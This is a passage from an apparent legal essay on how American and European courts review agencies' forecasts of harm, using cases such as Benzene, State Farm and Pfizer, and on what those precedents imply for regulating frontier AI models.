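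The evidence for this prediction was poor. The FCC had counts of minority-owned media outlets from before and after it relaxed two ownership rules in the 1990s. The number fell slightly at first and rose in later years, but nothing in the record showed that the relaxed rules had caused the rise. There were no data on ownership by women. Free Press, a media reform group, had submitted two studies as evidence that relaxing the rules had reduced ownership by both minorities and women. An appeals court told the FCC to do new empirical research or a deeper theoretical analysis.

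The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Federal Communications Commission v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021). Justice Brett Kavanaugh conceded that the FCC's data were far from perfect but thought this was normal for agencies. The Administrative Procedure Act does not impose a general duty to conduct or commission studies. The FCC had admitted the gaps, asked repeatedly for better data, and made a reasonable prediction from what it had. It had also considered the Free Press studies and thought they showed the same long-term rise in minority ownership as its own data. Kavanaugh noted that those studies looked only at the past and included no statistical analysis of what the new changes would do.

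In both cases the Court upheld a forecast that little harm would follow. An agency that declined to restrict an AI model, or lifted an existing restriction, could therefore rely on the same deference as an agency that expected a disaster. It could do so even if it had changed its mind soon after getting new leaders.

In *Prometheus*, the FCC treated the lack of contrary data as support for its prediction. This is more reasonable when the people who expect harm can collect the data. The reasoning fits AI badly because developers hold much of the data on frontier models. If an AI agency asked for evidence of harm and received none, the models might be safe, or companies might simply have kept their logs private. An agency that could have demanded the logs but did not would have a weaker case than the FCC had.

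### Forecasts that courts have rejected

Eighteen days after *Baltimore Gas*, the Supreme Court decided *State Farm*, which was about a forecast of seat belt use. In 1977 the federal government had required carmakers to fit new cars with airbags or automatic belts, both of which protect people without their having to do anything. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and it expected 60 percent of new cars to have airbags. By 1981, however, carmakers were planning to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and owners would be able to detach most of these belts permanently.

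The agency said it could no longer reliably predict even a 5-percentage-point increase in belt use. Since the requirement would cost about $1 billion, the agency repealed it. The carmakers' trade association argued that courts should review a repeal as lightly as a refusal to make a rule. The Court disagreed and applied the same test it would use for a new rule.

All nine justices thought that the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags. The agency still believed that airbags worked, but its explanation never discussed making them mandatory. The Court divided five to four on the belts. In surveys, drivers with automatic belts were more than twice as likely to buckle up as drivers with manual ones. The agency discounted these results because the buyers of cars with automatic belts were unusual and their cars would not start unless the belts were connected. The majority accepted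 this because how far a study generalises is a matter for the agency's expertise.

But the majority thought the agency had overlooked that a driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until somebody detaches it again. Between 20 and 50 percent of motorists already wore belts some of the time, so many of them might have become regular users by leaving the belt attached. The agency was free to conclude that this would not happen, but it had to consider the possibility. The four other justices thought the agency's explanation was adequate, though "by no means a model".

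The majority agreed that an agency may act under serious uncertainty, even without direct evidence for its conclusion. But the agency must explain the evidence it has, not merely recite the words "substantial uncertainty". When it repeals a rule, it should generally also explain why it is acting before looking for more evidence. An agency that dropped an AI testing requirement because the benefits were uncertain would have to give these explanations. An agency also could not justify a new requirement just by saying that the future of AI is uncertain.

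The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many challenges to federal rules, was even stricter in Business Roundtable v. SEC (2011). The Securities and Exchange Commission had required companies to include some shareholders' candidates for the board in their voting materials. By statute, the commission had to consider the rule's effects on efficiency, competition and capital formation. It predicted that the rule would improve companies' performance, and that boards might limit their costs by choosing not to campaign against the shareholders' candidates.

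The judges struck the rule down. They saw no evidence that boards would hold back, and thought the Commission had relied on two unpersuasive studies while discounting contrary ones. Critics accuse the judges of weighing the studies themselves. The decision is hard to reconcile fully with *Prometheus*, although the Securities and Exchange Commission had a specific duty to assess economic effects, whereas no statute required the FCC to study ownership by women and minorities. If Congress required an AI agency to justify its rules with a cost-benefit analysis, it would also give companies more to challenge.

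### Data that an agency could have obtained

The amount of evidence a court expects also depends on how much the agency could get. In 2004 the FCC, which had previously tolerated single swear words on television, decided that even one could violate the federal ban on indecent broadcasts. It then applied the new policy to two live awards shows on the Fox network, though it imposed no penalty. An appeals court faulted the agency for having no evidence that a single swear word does harm.

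In the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), a majority of five thought this was asking too much. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that nobody could demand a study lasting several years in which researchers deliberately exposed some children to indecent broadcasts and shielded others from all indecency. He thought a court could set aside a decision because an agency had failed to produce data "that can readily be obtained", as in *State Farm*, but should not insist on "obtaining the unobtainable".

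Scalia also accepted the FCC's prediction that broadcasters would use more expletives if the agency always exempted isolated ones. The appeals court had objected that no evidence supported this. Scalia called the prediction "an exercise in logic rather than clairvoyance", since the broadcasters plainly wanted the exemption.

Data on how often AI-assisted biological attacks succeed are unobtainable in this sense. But an agency can test whether a current model answers questions about laboratory work accurately, or whether an AI agent can break into a simulated network, so a court could reasonably fault it for guessing. Other data, such as a developer's logs, exist, but an agency's legal powers determine whether it can readily obtain them. A law that requires companies to report incidents may therefore also raise the amount of evidence that courts expect from the regulator.

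The FCC also benefited in *Fox* because Congress had already decided that indecent broadcasts harm children and had left the Commission to enforce the ban. If Congress told an agency to prevent AI catastrophes, the agency could similarly argue that it did not have to prove from scratch that the danger was worth regulating. An agency that inferred this task from a general consumer-protection law could not make that argument.

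### When a prediction fails

Courts can stop deferring to an agency's prediction if, after many years, the agency has no evidence for it. From 1965 the FCC favoured applicants for broadcasting licences who promised to manage their stations themselves, because it predicted that they would serve listeners better than absent owners. Susan Bechtel, an applicant for a radio licence in Delaware, challenged this policy. In Bechtel v. FCC (1992), the appeals court in Washington held that an agency with wide freedom to make predictions also has a duty to check over time whether its policies produce the benefits it predicted. The court sent the case back to the FCC, which defended the policy again. In 1993 the court struck the policy down because, after 28 years, the FCC still had no evidence that it worked.

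An AI forecast could become testable much sooner. If an agency predicts that the length of tasks agents can complete will double every four months, a year of new measurements should largely show whether it is right. But courts do not monitor agencies' forecasts, and Bechtel won only because she had a reason to sue and persisted through two rounds of litigation. A statutory deadline for reviewing the forecast would be more dependable. The law behind *Prometheus* required the FCC to reconsider its ownership rules every four years, though that would be far too long for most AI forecasts.

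An agency must also explain a change in policy. The Supreme Court held in *Fox* that the reasons for the new policy need not be better than those for the old one, but that the agency must give a more detailed justification if the new policy depends on factual findings that contradict its earlier ones, or if people have come to rely heavily on the old policy. If an agency finds in spring that no model can carry out a certain cyberattack, and in autumn that one can, it should say what changed. This will usually be easy if a developer has released a more capable model in the meantime.

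### The effect of Loper Bright

A 1984 decision known as Chevron also required American courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Supreme Court overruled Chevron in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find an agency's view persuasive. The majority noted that the Administrative Procedure Act requires deferential review of agencies' policymaking and fact-finding, so the decision left the rules for reviewing facts and predictions in place.

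Courts review a forecast differently from the legal threshold it has to meet. Suppose Congress lets an agency block any model that poses a "serious risk" of mass casualties, and the agency blocks one because it estimates a 1 percent chance that the model will contribute to an attack. A court would review the estimate deferentially because it is a prediction. But whether a 1 percent chance can be a "serious risk" is partly a question about the statute, which judges would answer for themselves. A company with a weak case against the estimate would do better to challenge the agency's reading of the threshold.

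Congress could reduce this problem by writing a probability into the law or by clearly leaving the choice to the agency. The majority in Loper Bright accepted that some statutes give agencies this kind of discretion, for instance with words like "appropriate" or "reasonable". In those cases, the majority said, judges should check only that the agency stays within the limits Congress set and reasons sensibly.

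A year later, the Court again supported deference to agency predictions in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. An appeals court faulted the board's environmental study for not properly examining the extra drilling and refining that the railway might cause. The Supreme Court reversed without a dissent. Kavanaugh's majority opinion cited *Baltimore Gas* and said that courts should be at their most deferential when an agency makes speculative assessments or predictive or scientific judgments. In both cases, deference allowed a project to go ahead despite fears about its consequences. The environmental statute in both cases requires agencies to study the effects of their decisions but does not forbid harmful decisions, so a court might look more closely at a prediction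 used to keep a product off the market.

### Predictions that justify limits on speech

Courts defer less to predictions that the government uses to restrict speech. In *Fox*, the broadcasters asked the Supreme Court to apply a stricter form of arbitrary-and-capricious review because the case involved speech. The Court refused and treated the constitutional question separately. A federal rule on what AI models may write could therefore pass ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review and still violate the First Amendment. The First Amendment also applies to limits that legislatures write into statutes.

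The test depends largely on whether a law singles out speech for its content. In Turner Broadcasting v. FCC, cable companies challenged a federal law that made them carry local television stations. Congress had predicted that without the law, the companies would drop many of these stations and some would not survive. The Court considered the law content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important government interest and a law that does not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. In 1994 it sent the case back for more evidence that the stations were in danger. In 1997 it upheld the law five to four, because Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence.

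In TikTok v. Garland (2025), the Court accepted a prediction about national security. A 2024 law required the Chinese company ByteDance to give up control of TikTok or see the app banned in the United States. The government feared that China would use ByteDance to collect data on about 170 million American users. TikTok said this was unlikely. The Court assumed the law affected speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it. It deferred to the government's informed judgment about the danger and did not require proof that China had already obtained data this way. The decision would help a regulator that wanted to act before the first incident, particularly against a threat from a foreign power, although the Court emphasized that its ruling was narrow.

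California lost a similar argument in Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), after it banned the sale of violent video games to minors. The law singled out games for their content, so the state had to pass strict scrutiny by identifying an actual problem and showing that it needed to restrict speech to solve it. California cited studies linking violent games to aggression but admitted it could not show that the games directly caused harm. It asked the Court to accept the legislature's prediction, as in Turner. Scalia, writing for the majority, replied that Turner involved a content-neutral law, whereas California bore the risk of uncertainty and could not rely on ambiguous proof.

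Two years earlier, in *Fox*, Scalia had said that nobody could demand a controlled study of how swearing on television affects children. The two opinions are consistent because they apply different tests, but a government with equally uncertain evidence of harm to children won one case and lost the other. Broadcasters also have weaker First Amendment rights than most speakers. The Supreme Court's reason, in its 1978 decision on newspaper owners, was that far more people want to broadcast than there are frequencies, so the government has to choose among them. AI developers do not need a scarce frequency, so this reason for giving regulators more freedom would not apply to them.

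Courts have not settled whether an AI model's output is protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. If higher courts decide that it is, a law that forbids models to explain how to grow a dangerous virus would probably be a content-based restriction. A developer's admission that it "cannot rule out" helping someone build a weapon could then closely resemble the ambiguous proof that failed in Brown.

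The government would still have some good arguments. The First Amendment does not protect speech that forms part of a crime. And in Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even though the ban restricted speech based on its content. The justices deferred to official predictions about how such groups would benefit, so a ban on instructions for biological weapons might have a better chance of surviving in court than a ban on violent games. Requiring developers to protect their models from theft, or to limit agents' access to outside networks, would be easier to defend because it does not restrict the content of a model's output. Duties to publish safety information are harder to classify, since the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak.

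## What American risk statutes require before harm occurs

Many American safety laws let an agency act before anyone is harmed, but they word the required danger differently. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, officials could restrict a petrol additive that "will endanger" public health. Under other laws, an agency must show that a workplace is not "safe", that a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", or that a business practice is "likely to cause substantial injury". The same evidence can satisfy one of these tests and fail another, and judges decide for themselves what the words mean.

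### "Will endanger"

Fuel companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to stop engines from knocking, and by the mid-1970s about 90 percent of American petrol contained it. Nobody seriously disputed that lead is toxic in high concentrations or that people can absorb it from the air. About 90 percent of the lead in the air came from vehicles. But people also took in lead with their food, and some young children ate flakes of old paint. Lead in the blood does the same damage whatever its source, so researchers struggled to isolate the effect of exhaust. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nevertheless concluded that these emissions presented "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children. It ordered refiners to reduce the average lead content of petrol to 0.5 grams per gallon over five years.

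Ethyl Corporation and other manufacturers and refiners sued, arguing that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. Ethyl added that the harm must at least be probable. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected both readings by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that a hurricane can endanger a town even if the town then escapes unharmed. He also compared the phrase with another section of the same Act, which let EPA set national air quality standards only for a pollutant that "has an adverse effect" on health. Wright thought Congress had required proof of actual harm there because listing a pollutant forced every state to clean up its air on a fixed timetable.

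Wright refused to set a minimum probability. He reasoned that a small chance of a great harm can endanger the public, and so can a larger chance of a lesser harm. EPA could therefore rely on trends, preliminary results, projections from imperfect data, and relationships that scientists suspected but had not fully established. It could not act on "hunches or wild guesses". The House had passed a version of the bill requiring "specific findings" from medical and scientific evidence, but Congress dropped this requirement from the final law. Wright took the change to mean that EPA's decision was partly a policy judgment about risk, which the agency had to explain but did not have to prove like an ordinary fact.

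Ethyl also argued that lead from petrol could be regulated only if it was dangerous by itself. Wright replied that if someone has 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from the air and another 30 from food, the total is a definite threat to health, even though neither amount would be on its own. AI developers may similarly argue that their model adds little to what an attacker can already learn from a search engine or a rival's model. Under a statute read this way, that argument would not be a complete defence if the model contributed significantly to the total danger.

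In the main dissent in *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Malcolm Wilkey called the disagreement about the legal standard a matter of semantics and argued that EPA lacked the evidence to meet even its own wording of the standard. He quoted critical comments from every other government department that EPA had consulted. The Department of Commerce called EPA's position "largely conjectural", and the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare saw no firm evidence that lead from petrol harmed the general public. EPA then published a third review of the health evidence on the same day as its final rule, without a formal comment period, so these departments never assessed the new studies in it.

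Wilkey also came close to demanding one standard for past and future harm. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), he saw no distinction between actual and potential harm, or between "risks" and "facts", and thought the decision should rest on medical and scientific evidence alone. His procedural complaint was strong, since outside experts might have found errors in the new studies. His doubts about the science look weaker now. A national health survey found that Americans' average blood lead fell by about 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. This supports EPA's prediction but cannot show that the evidence was good enough in 1973.

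In 1977 Congress endorsed Wright's approach by amending several parts of the Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare. In February 2026 EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases met this test. It did so mainly because it now believed the Act gave it no authority to regulate vehicle emissions over global climate change, not because it had reassessed the danger. Public-health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit the same month.

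### Stopping pollution without closing the plant

A danger to the public may not be urgent enough to justify closing the company that causes it. Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore in Minnesota and dumped the waste rock in Lake Superior. The waste contained fibres resembling asbestos, and Duluth and other towns drew their drinking water from the lake. Doctors knew that inhaling asbestos causes cancer, but the evidence that swallowing it does was inconclusive. The federal government, three states and several environmental groups sued, and in April 1974 a trial judge ordered the plant to close at once.

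In 1975 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, agreed that the company had to stop. The federal water pollution law then in force covered discharges "endangering the health or welfare of persons". The judges relied on an "acceptable but unproved medical theory", which they thought raised a reasonable medical concern. They did not find that the waste would probably cause cancer.

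But the court gave the company a reasonable time to move its dumping onto land. It considered the danger neither imminent nor certain, and the plant accounted for 12 percent of the country's iron ore production, according to *Compromise on Taconite*, in the magazine *Resources*. The evidence was enough to justify an order under the statute, but because it was weak, the company got more time to comply. The company kept dumping in the lake until 1980.

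A regulator could treat an AI model the same way, for example by giving its developer three months to add safeguards while customers keep using it. This makes most sense when harm builds up slowly, as with a carcinogen. If the fear is that criminals will download the model and keep it, even a few days' delay could defeat the purpose of the order.

### "Significant risk"

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) decided to cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but the Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980) described the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million as "sketchy at best". OSHA relied on a general policy for carcinogens, under which it would set the limit as low as companies could feasibly achieve unless industry could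 prove that some level was safe.

In the Benzene case (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down OSHA's new limit on benzene exposure. The relevant provisions required workplace standards to be "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment", but did not contain the words "significant risk". Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned in the lead opinion that a workplace is unsafe only if it exposes workers to a significant risk, so OSHA had to find such a risk before tightening a limit. He feared that the agency could otherwise impose enormous costs on industry over thousands of suspected carcinogens, with little benefit.

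Stevens wrote that if a drink of chlorinated water has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk is clearly not significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2 percent benzene has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, he wrote, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and try to reduce it. The second risk is a million times greater than the first, and Stevens left the agency to decide where between them a risk becomes significant.

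Stevens required OSHA to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million presented a significant risk. This is the ordinary civil standard of proof, but it applies to the existence of the risk, so OSHA could meet it even if any individual worker was very unlikely to die. Stevens also said that OSHA did not need anything like scientific certainty and did not have to wait for deaths. It could interpret the data using cautious assumptions, as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supported them.

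OSHA might have been able to defend its limit with the industry's own numbers. An industry witness had calculated that, even on the most cautious assumptions, existing exposures would kill at most two of about 30,000 workers every six years. At that rate, 15 of them would die over a 45-year career, a risk of one in 2,000. That is half the one-in-a-thousand risk in Stevens's example, but far closer to it than to one in a billion. OSHA declined to rely on the calculation and produced no estimate of its own. In 1987 it readopted the limit of 1 part per million, this time with numerical risk estimates.

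Only three justices endorsed the part of the opinion containing the examples and the standard of proof. Justice Lewis Powell, who joined most of the rest, thought OSHA could rely on expert opinion if no known method allowed a reasonable numerical estimate. His view would help an AI regulator more, since nobody has a proven method for calculating the chance that a model will contribute to a biological attack. But he would also have required the agency to show that the costs of its rule were reasonable compared with the benefits.

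If an AI law used the words "significant risk", and an agency reasonably considered any chance above 1 percent significant, the agency would only need to show that the chance of a hospital shutdown was probably higher than that. It could rely on the university team's 5 percent estimate without proving that the figure was exactly right. Stevens's numbers would be a poor guide to setting the threshold, because they describe one person's chance of dying, whereas a shutdown would affect many patients at once. A developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability would not be enough by itself, because the agency has the burden of proof. Stevens noted that Congress had reversed this burden in some other laws on toxic substances. Under an AI law that did the same, the developer's statement could be enough to keep a model off the market.

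Stevens also suggested that OSHA could require air monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less benzene than the legal limit. The agency could use the results to check its assumptions and tighten the limit if they were wrong. Under another law, EPA can order tests before it has established a significant risk.

### "May present an unreasonable risk"

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires EPA to order testing if a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, existing data are inadequate, and tests are necessary to fill the gap. EPA does not first have to prove that the chemical is dangerous, because the tests are meant to help determine that.

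In Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA (1988), manufacturers challenged an EPA order to test 2-ethylhexanoic acid, an industrial chemical. They argued that EPA had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not. The D.C. Circuit held that EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical" basis for suspecting that people were exposed to the chemical and that it was toxic enough at that exposure to present an unreasonable risk. EPA could infer exposure from how workers handled the chemical, though companies could try to rebut the inference.

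The agency still needed substantial evidence, which an agency can have even for a suspicion. If a developer's previous model could solve half of a set of hacking exercises, and outsiders have confirmed the result, there is good reason to test its next model on the same exercises. A regulator wouldn't need to believe that the new model is probably dangerous to order the test. A blogger's guess about the new model, however, would be too weak on its own to justify the order, even under this low threshold.

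### Two bans that failed

The Consumer Product Safety Commission banned urea-formaldehyde foam insulation from homes and schools in 1982. The Commission needed substantial evidence that the ban was reasonably necessary to deal with an unreasonable risk of injury. It estimated that the foam could cause up to 51 cancers for every million people exposed, using a computer model that relied mainly on one experiment. In that experiment, about 240 rats breathed the highest dose of formaldehyde, and 103 of them developed nasal cancer.

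The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, overturned the ban in Gulf South Insulation v. CPSC (1983). The judges thought a single experiment of this size could not support such a precise estimate, because 20 more or 20 fewer rats with cancer would have changed the result drastically. They also objected that the Commission had taken many of its air measurements in homes whose occupants had complained, so the sample probably overstated normal exposure.

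The complaint about the number of rats was not very convincing. With 103 cancers among 240 rats, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 37 to 49 percent, or about 15 rats in either direction, so a swing of 20 would be unusual. The bigger problem was that the rats had breathed roughly a hundred times as much formaldehyde as people in insulated homes. Testing more rats at the same dose would not have shown what happens at a level a hundred times lower. A forecast based on AI tests has a similar weakness if it treats a model's success against a poorly defended practice network as good evidence of its chances against a real bank. The court's point about the homes seems sound, and it would also apply to an agency that estimated how often AI agents fail by counting user complaints.

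EPA had strong evidence of harm when it banned almost all asbestos products in 1989. Asbestos had already killed many thousands of workers, and the agency had spent ten years preparing the rule. It estimated the ban would save 148 to 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. The Fifth Circuit still overturned most of the ban in Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA (1991).

The judges accepted that asbestos causes cancer. But to restrict a chemical under the Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA needed substantial evidence of an unreasonable risk and had to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. The court found that EPA had not properly considered milder options, such as warning labels or controls on how people used each product. It also found that EPA had not adequately examined whether the substitutes were dangerous, including whether brakes made without asbestos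 would cause more road accidents. For some products, the court thought it unreasonable to spend $200 million to $300 million to save about seven lives over 13 years.

Documented deaths could not fill these gaps, because they showed what asbestos had done but not whether a ban was better than the alternatives. An AI regulator could fail in the same way after a well-documented incident. If it banned a type of agent under a "least burdensome" requirement, it would have to explain why requiring human approval for risky actions was not enough.

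In 2016 Congress removed the Toxic Substances Control Act's requirement that EPA choose the "least burdensome" restriction on a chemical. EPA must now ignore costs when it decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, but it still considers them when it chooses a restriction. In 2024 it used the amended law to ban the continuing uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported into the United States. The ban was much easier because of the new wording, and also because industry had already abandoned most uses of asbestos, which left fewer costs to challenge.

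### "Likely to cause substantial injury"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against AI companies under a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury" that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. This definition does not require the injury to have happened already.

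In September 2024 the FTC applied this definition to Rytr, a company whose AI writing assistant offered templates for 43 kinds of text, including customer reviews. In one example from the FTC's *Complaint*, a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the tool wrote a review claiming that the owner's dog was shedding less. Subscribers to Rytr's unlimited plan could generate any number of reviews. Twenty-four subscribers had each produced more than 10,000, and one had produced over 83,000 for moving and packing services. The FTC alleged that the review tool was likely to cause substantial injury because its only likely use was to deceive shoppers. It also accused Rytr of giving others the means to deceive. Rytr settled by agreeing not to offer any review-writing service, and the Commission made the order final in December 2024.

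Two of the five commissioners dissented. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) pointed out that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted a review from the tool, and had assumed in its complaint that users would publish the drafts without correcting them. "Unfairness requires proof—not speculation—of harm", Holyoak wrote. She also thought the FTC had ignored the benefits of a tool that helped honest customers write reviews more quickly.

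Andrew Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, focused on the charge that Rytr had given others the means to deceive. He argued that if a product were illegal merely because someone might use it to write something false, pencils and printers would be illegal too. He thought the seller of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will break the law with it. He conceded that he might have supported the complaint if the tool had no legitimate use.

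Public comments were similarly divided. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, argued in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) that speculative harms did not meet the legal test. Consumer Reports (2024), a consumer organisation, thought the tool's likely use would lead to "substantial and foreseeable" injury.

Holyoak's demand for proof of harm goes too far if it means harm that has already happened, because the statute also covers likely injury. But she was right that the FTC had not investigated enough. The 83,000 reviews of moving companies are suspicious because hardly anyone could honestly write that many. The FTC already had some of the drafts and could have searched review sites for the same text. A few matches would have greatly strengthened its case, and finding none would have been a reason to doubt it. Even with matches, the evidence would have supported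 action against the subscribers who published fake reviews more clearly than a ban that also affected honest users.

On 22 December 2025 the FTC cancelled the order, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order Pursuant to White House AI Action*. By then Ferguson was chairman, and he and the only other commissioner, Mark Meador, voted in favour. The White House had told the agency, in its AI Action Plan, to review past orders that might "unduly burden AI innovation". In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the Commission concluded that the complaint did not contain enough facts to show that substantial injury was likely, or that the harm outweighed the benefits. It did not claim to have new evidence about how customers had used the tool. When the Commission issued the original order, it had reached the opposite conclusion by applying the same statutory wording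 to the same complaint.

No court ruled on either decision. Rytr agreed to the original order and later to its cancellation, so neither the company nor the agency had a reason to ask a judge what "likely" meant. Holyoak had warned in her dissent that the FTC was using settlements to advance theories that might fail in court. Canceling the order by consent also avoids court review, and leaves other AI companies with little guidance on what a future Commission might do.

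A case about LabMD, a medical laboratory, gives a better idea of how judges might read "likely." Information about roughly 9,300 patients had been available on a file-sharing network, but the FTC could not identify anyone who had suffered identity theft as a result. In 2016 the FTC ruled against LabMD and issued an order, deciding that even a low probability of injury could count as "likely" if the injury would be large enough. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, suspended the order that year because it doubted that a low probability could be "likely." In 2018 the court threw out the order because its terms were too vague to enforce, without settling what "likely" means.

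If other judges shared those doubts, the FTC could not rely on a 5 percent chance that AI agents would shut down a hospital, however good the evidence for the estimate and however many patients might die. Under a statute that said "endanger," an agency could weigh the number of deaths, as Wright did in *Ethyl*, and might be able to act on the same 5 percent chance.

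## Precaution and prediction in European courts

European Union (EU) law sometimes lets officials restrict a product without showing that it will probably hurt anyone. This is allowed under the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty about a serious risk does not by itself bar protective action. But when the European Commission, the EU's executive body, blocks a company merger, EU courts require it to show that the merger would more likely than not harm competition. A forecast of a rare AI disaster could meet the standard for precaution but would almost always fail the one for mergers.

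### Antibiotics in animal feed

In the 1990s European farmers added the antibiotic virginiamycin to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. It belongs to the streptogramins, a family of drugs that doctors in some countries gave to people with infections. Some scientists feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to these drugs and pass the resistance on to humans. Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed, relying mainly on a report from its national veterinary laboratory. According to Segnana in *The Precautionary Principle* (2002), the report conceded that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors did not yet give streptogramins to patients, though they might need to later.

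The Commission asked the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition for its opinion. In July 1998 the committee replied that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, and that a full risk assessment was impossible without figures for how much resistance passed from livestock. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence of such transfer, but the committee said only that the experiment added nothing new. In December the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, nevertheless withdrew the EU-wide authorisation of virginiamycin and three other antibiotics.

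Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued and asked the court to suspend the ban until it had decided the case. In 1999 the president of the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, refused. He thought that a transfer of resistance to humans could not be ruled out and would have very serious consequences, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. His reasoning resembles a developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, but he was deciding only whether the ban should stay in force during the lawsuit.

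In Pfizer Animal Health v Council (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld the EU's ban on the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed. It held that the EU institutions could act without conclusive evidence of a risk to human health, and before anyone fell ill. But they could not rely on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning one based on conjecture that had not been scientifically verified. The available data had to adequately support the existence of the risk.

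A harm can therefore be entirely in the future without being hypothetical in this sense. The court accepted three scientific studies as support for a link between virginiamycin in feed and resistance in humans, although none was conclusive. If a model gave novices accurate help with dangerous laboratory work in several well-run experiments, a regulator would have similar support for restricting it. Without such evidence, the argument that a sufficiently capable model might one day help someone build a weapon would probably fail.

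The Court of First Instance also held that regulators may not demand zero risk. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the parallel case brought by another manufacturer, it reasoned that nobody can prove scientifically that a feed additive will never cause harm. The same is true of an AI model, so under this approach a regulator could not ban one merely because its developer had failed to prove it completely safe.

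Pfizer argued that doctors were treating the relevant infections successfully, that new antibiotics would soon be available, and that resistant bacteria endangered only patients with weak immune systems. The court rejected all three arguments. It thought the institutions could protect vulnerable patients and preserve as many antibiotics as possible, especially since resistance is virtually irreversible. The Council had called the ban an interim measure that it might reconsider after more research. In 2006 the EU extended the ban to every remaining antibiotic used to promote growth.

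### What a risk assessment must contain

Before officials take precautionary measures on a complex technical question, experts must carry out a scientific risk assessment. The court described the usual steps in *Alpharma*, and they also fit the hospital example fairly well.

| Step | Virginiamycin | AI agents and hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the hazard | Bacteria in animals become resistant to the drug | Agents can break into computer networks |
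| Characterise the hazard | Some human infections become harder to treat | A shutdown delays care and may kill patients |
| Assess exposure | How often resistance passes from animals to people | How many attackers have the agents, and how many hospitals are vulnerable |
| Characterise the risk | How probable and how serious the loss of treatments is | How probable and how serious a shutdown is |

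The experts must be independent and work transparently from the best available data and the latest international research. Their assessment must be as thorough as the circumstances allow and give officials enough information to judge whether the risk exceeds the level they consider acceptable.

A risk assessment does not have to be complete. The animal nutrition committee wanted more figures for the exposure step, and the Council acted without them. An AI regulator would often have the same gap, because laboratories can test what an agent does more easily than they can find out who will misuse it. Under *Alpharma*, the regulator could still act if the possible harm was serious enough.

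Officials, not scientists, decide how much risk is acceptable. They may consider how severe the harm would be, whether it could be reversed and whether it might be delayed. Judges intervene only if the officials made a manifest error, misused their powers or clearly exceeded their discretion. Segnana defends leaving the decision to officials by arguing that scientists have no democratic mandate to decide which risks a society should accept.

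To keep politicians from ignoring inconvenient science, the court required institutions that reject their experts' opinion to explain why, at a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion. It applied this demanding rule leniently. It held that the committee's brief reply about the rats was not a proper scientific opinion and that the institutions should normally have obtained one, but it excused them because they already had the earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's own comments.

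The court was similarly lenient about the choice of measure. EU law requires officials to choose the least onerous of several suitable measures, much like the American statute under which a court struck down most of the 1989 asbestos ban. But in *Alpharma* the court said it would overturn a measure in this field only if it was manifestly inappropriate. An American court with the same evidence might well have sent the ban in *Alpharma* back to officials to examine the alternatives more closely.

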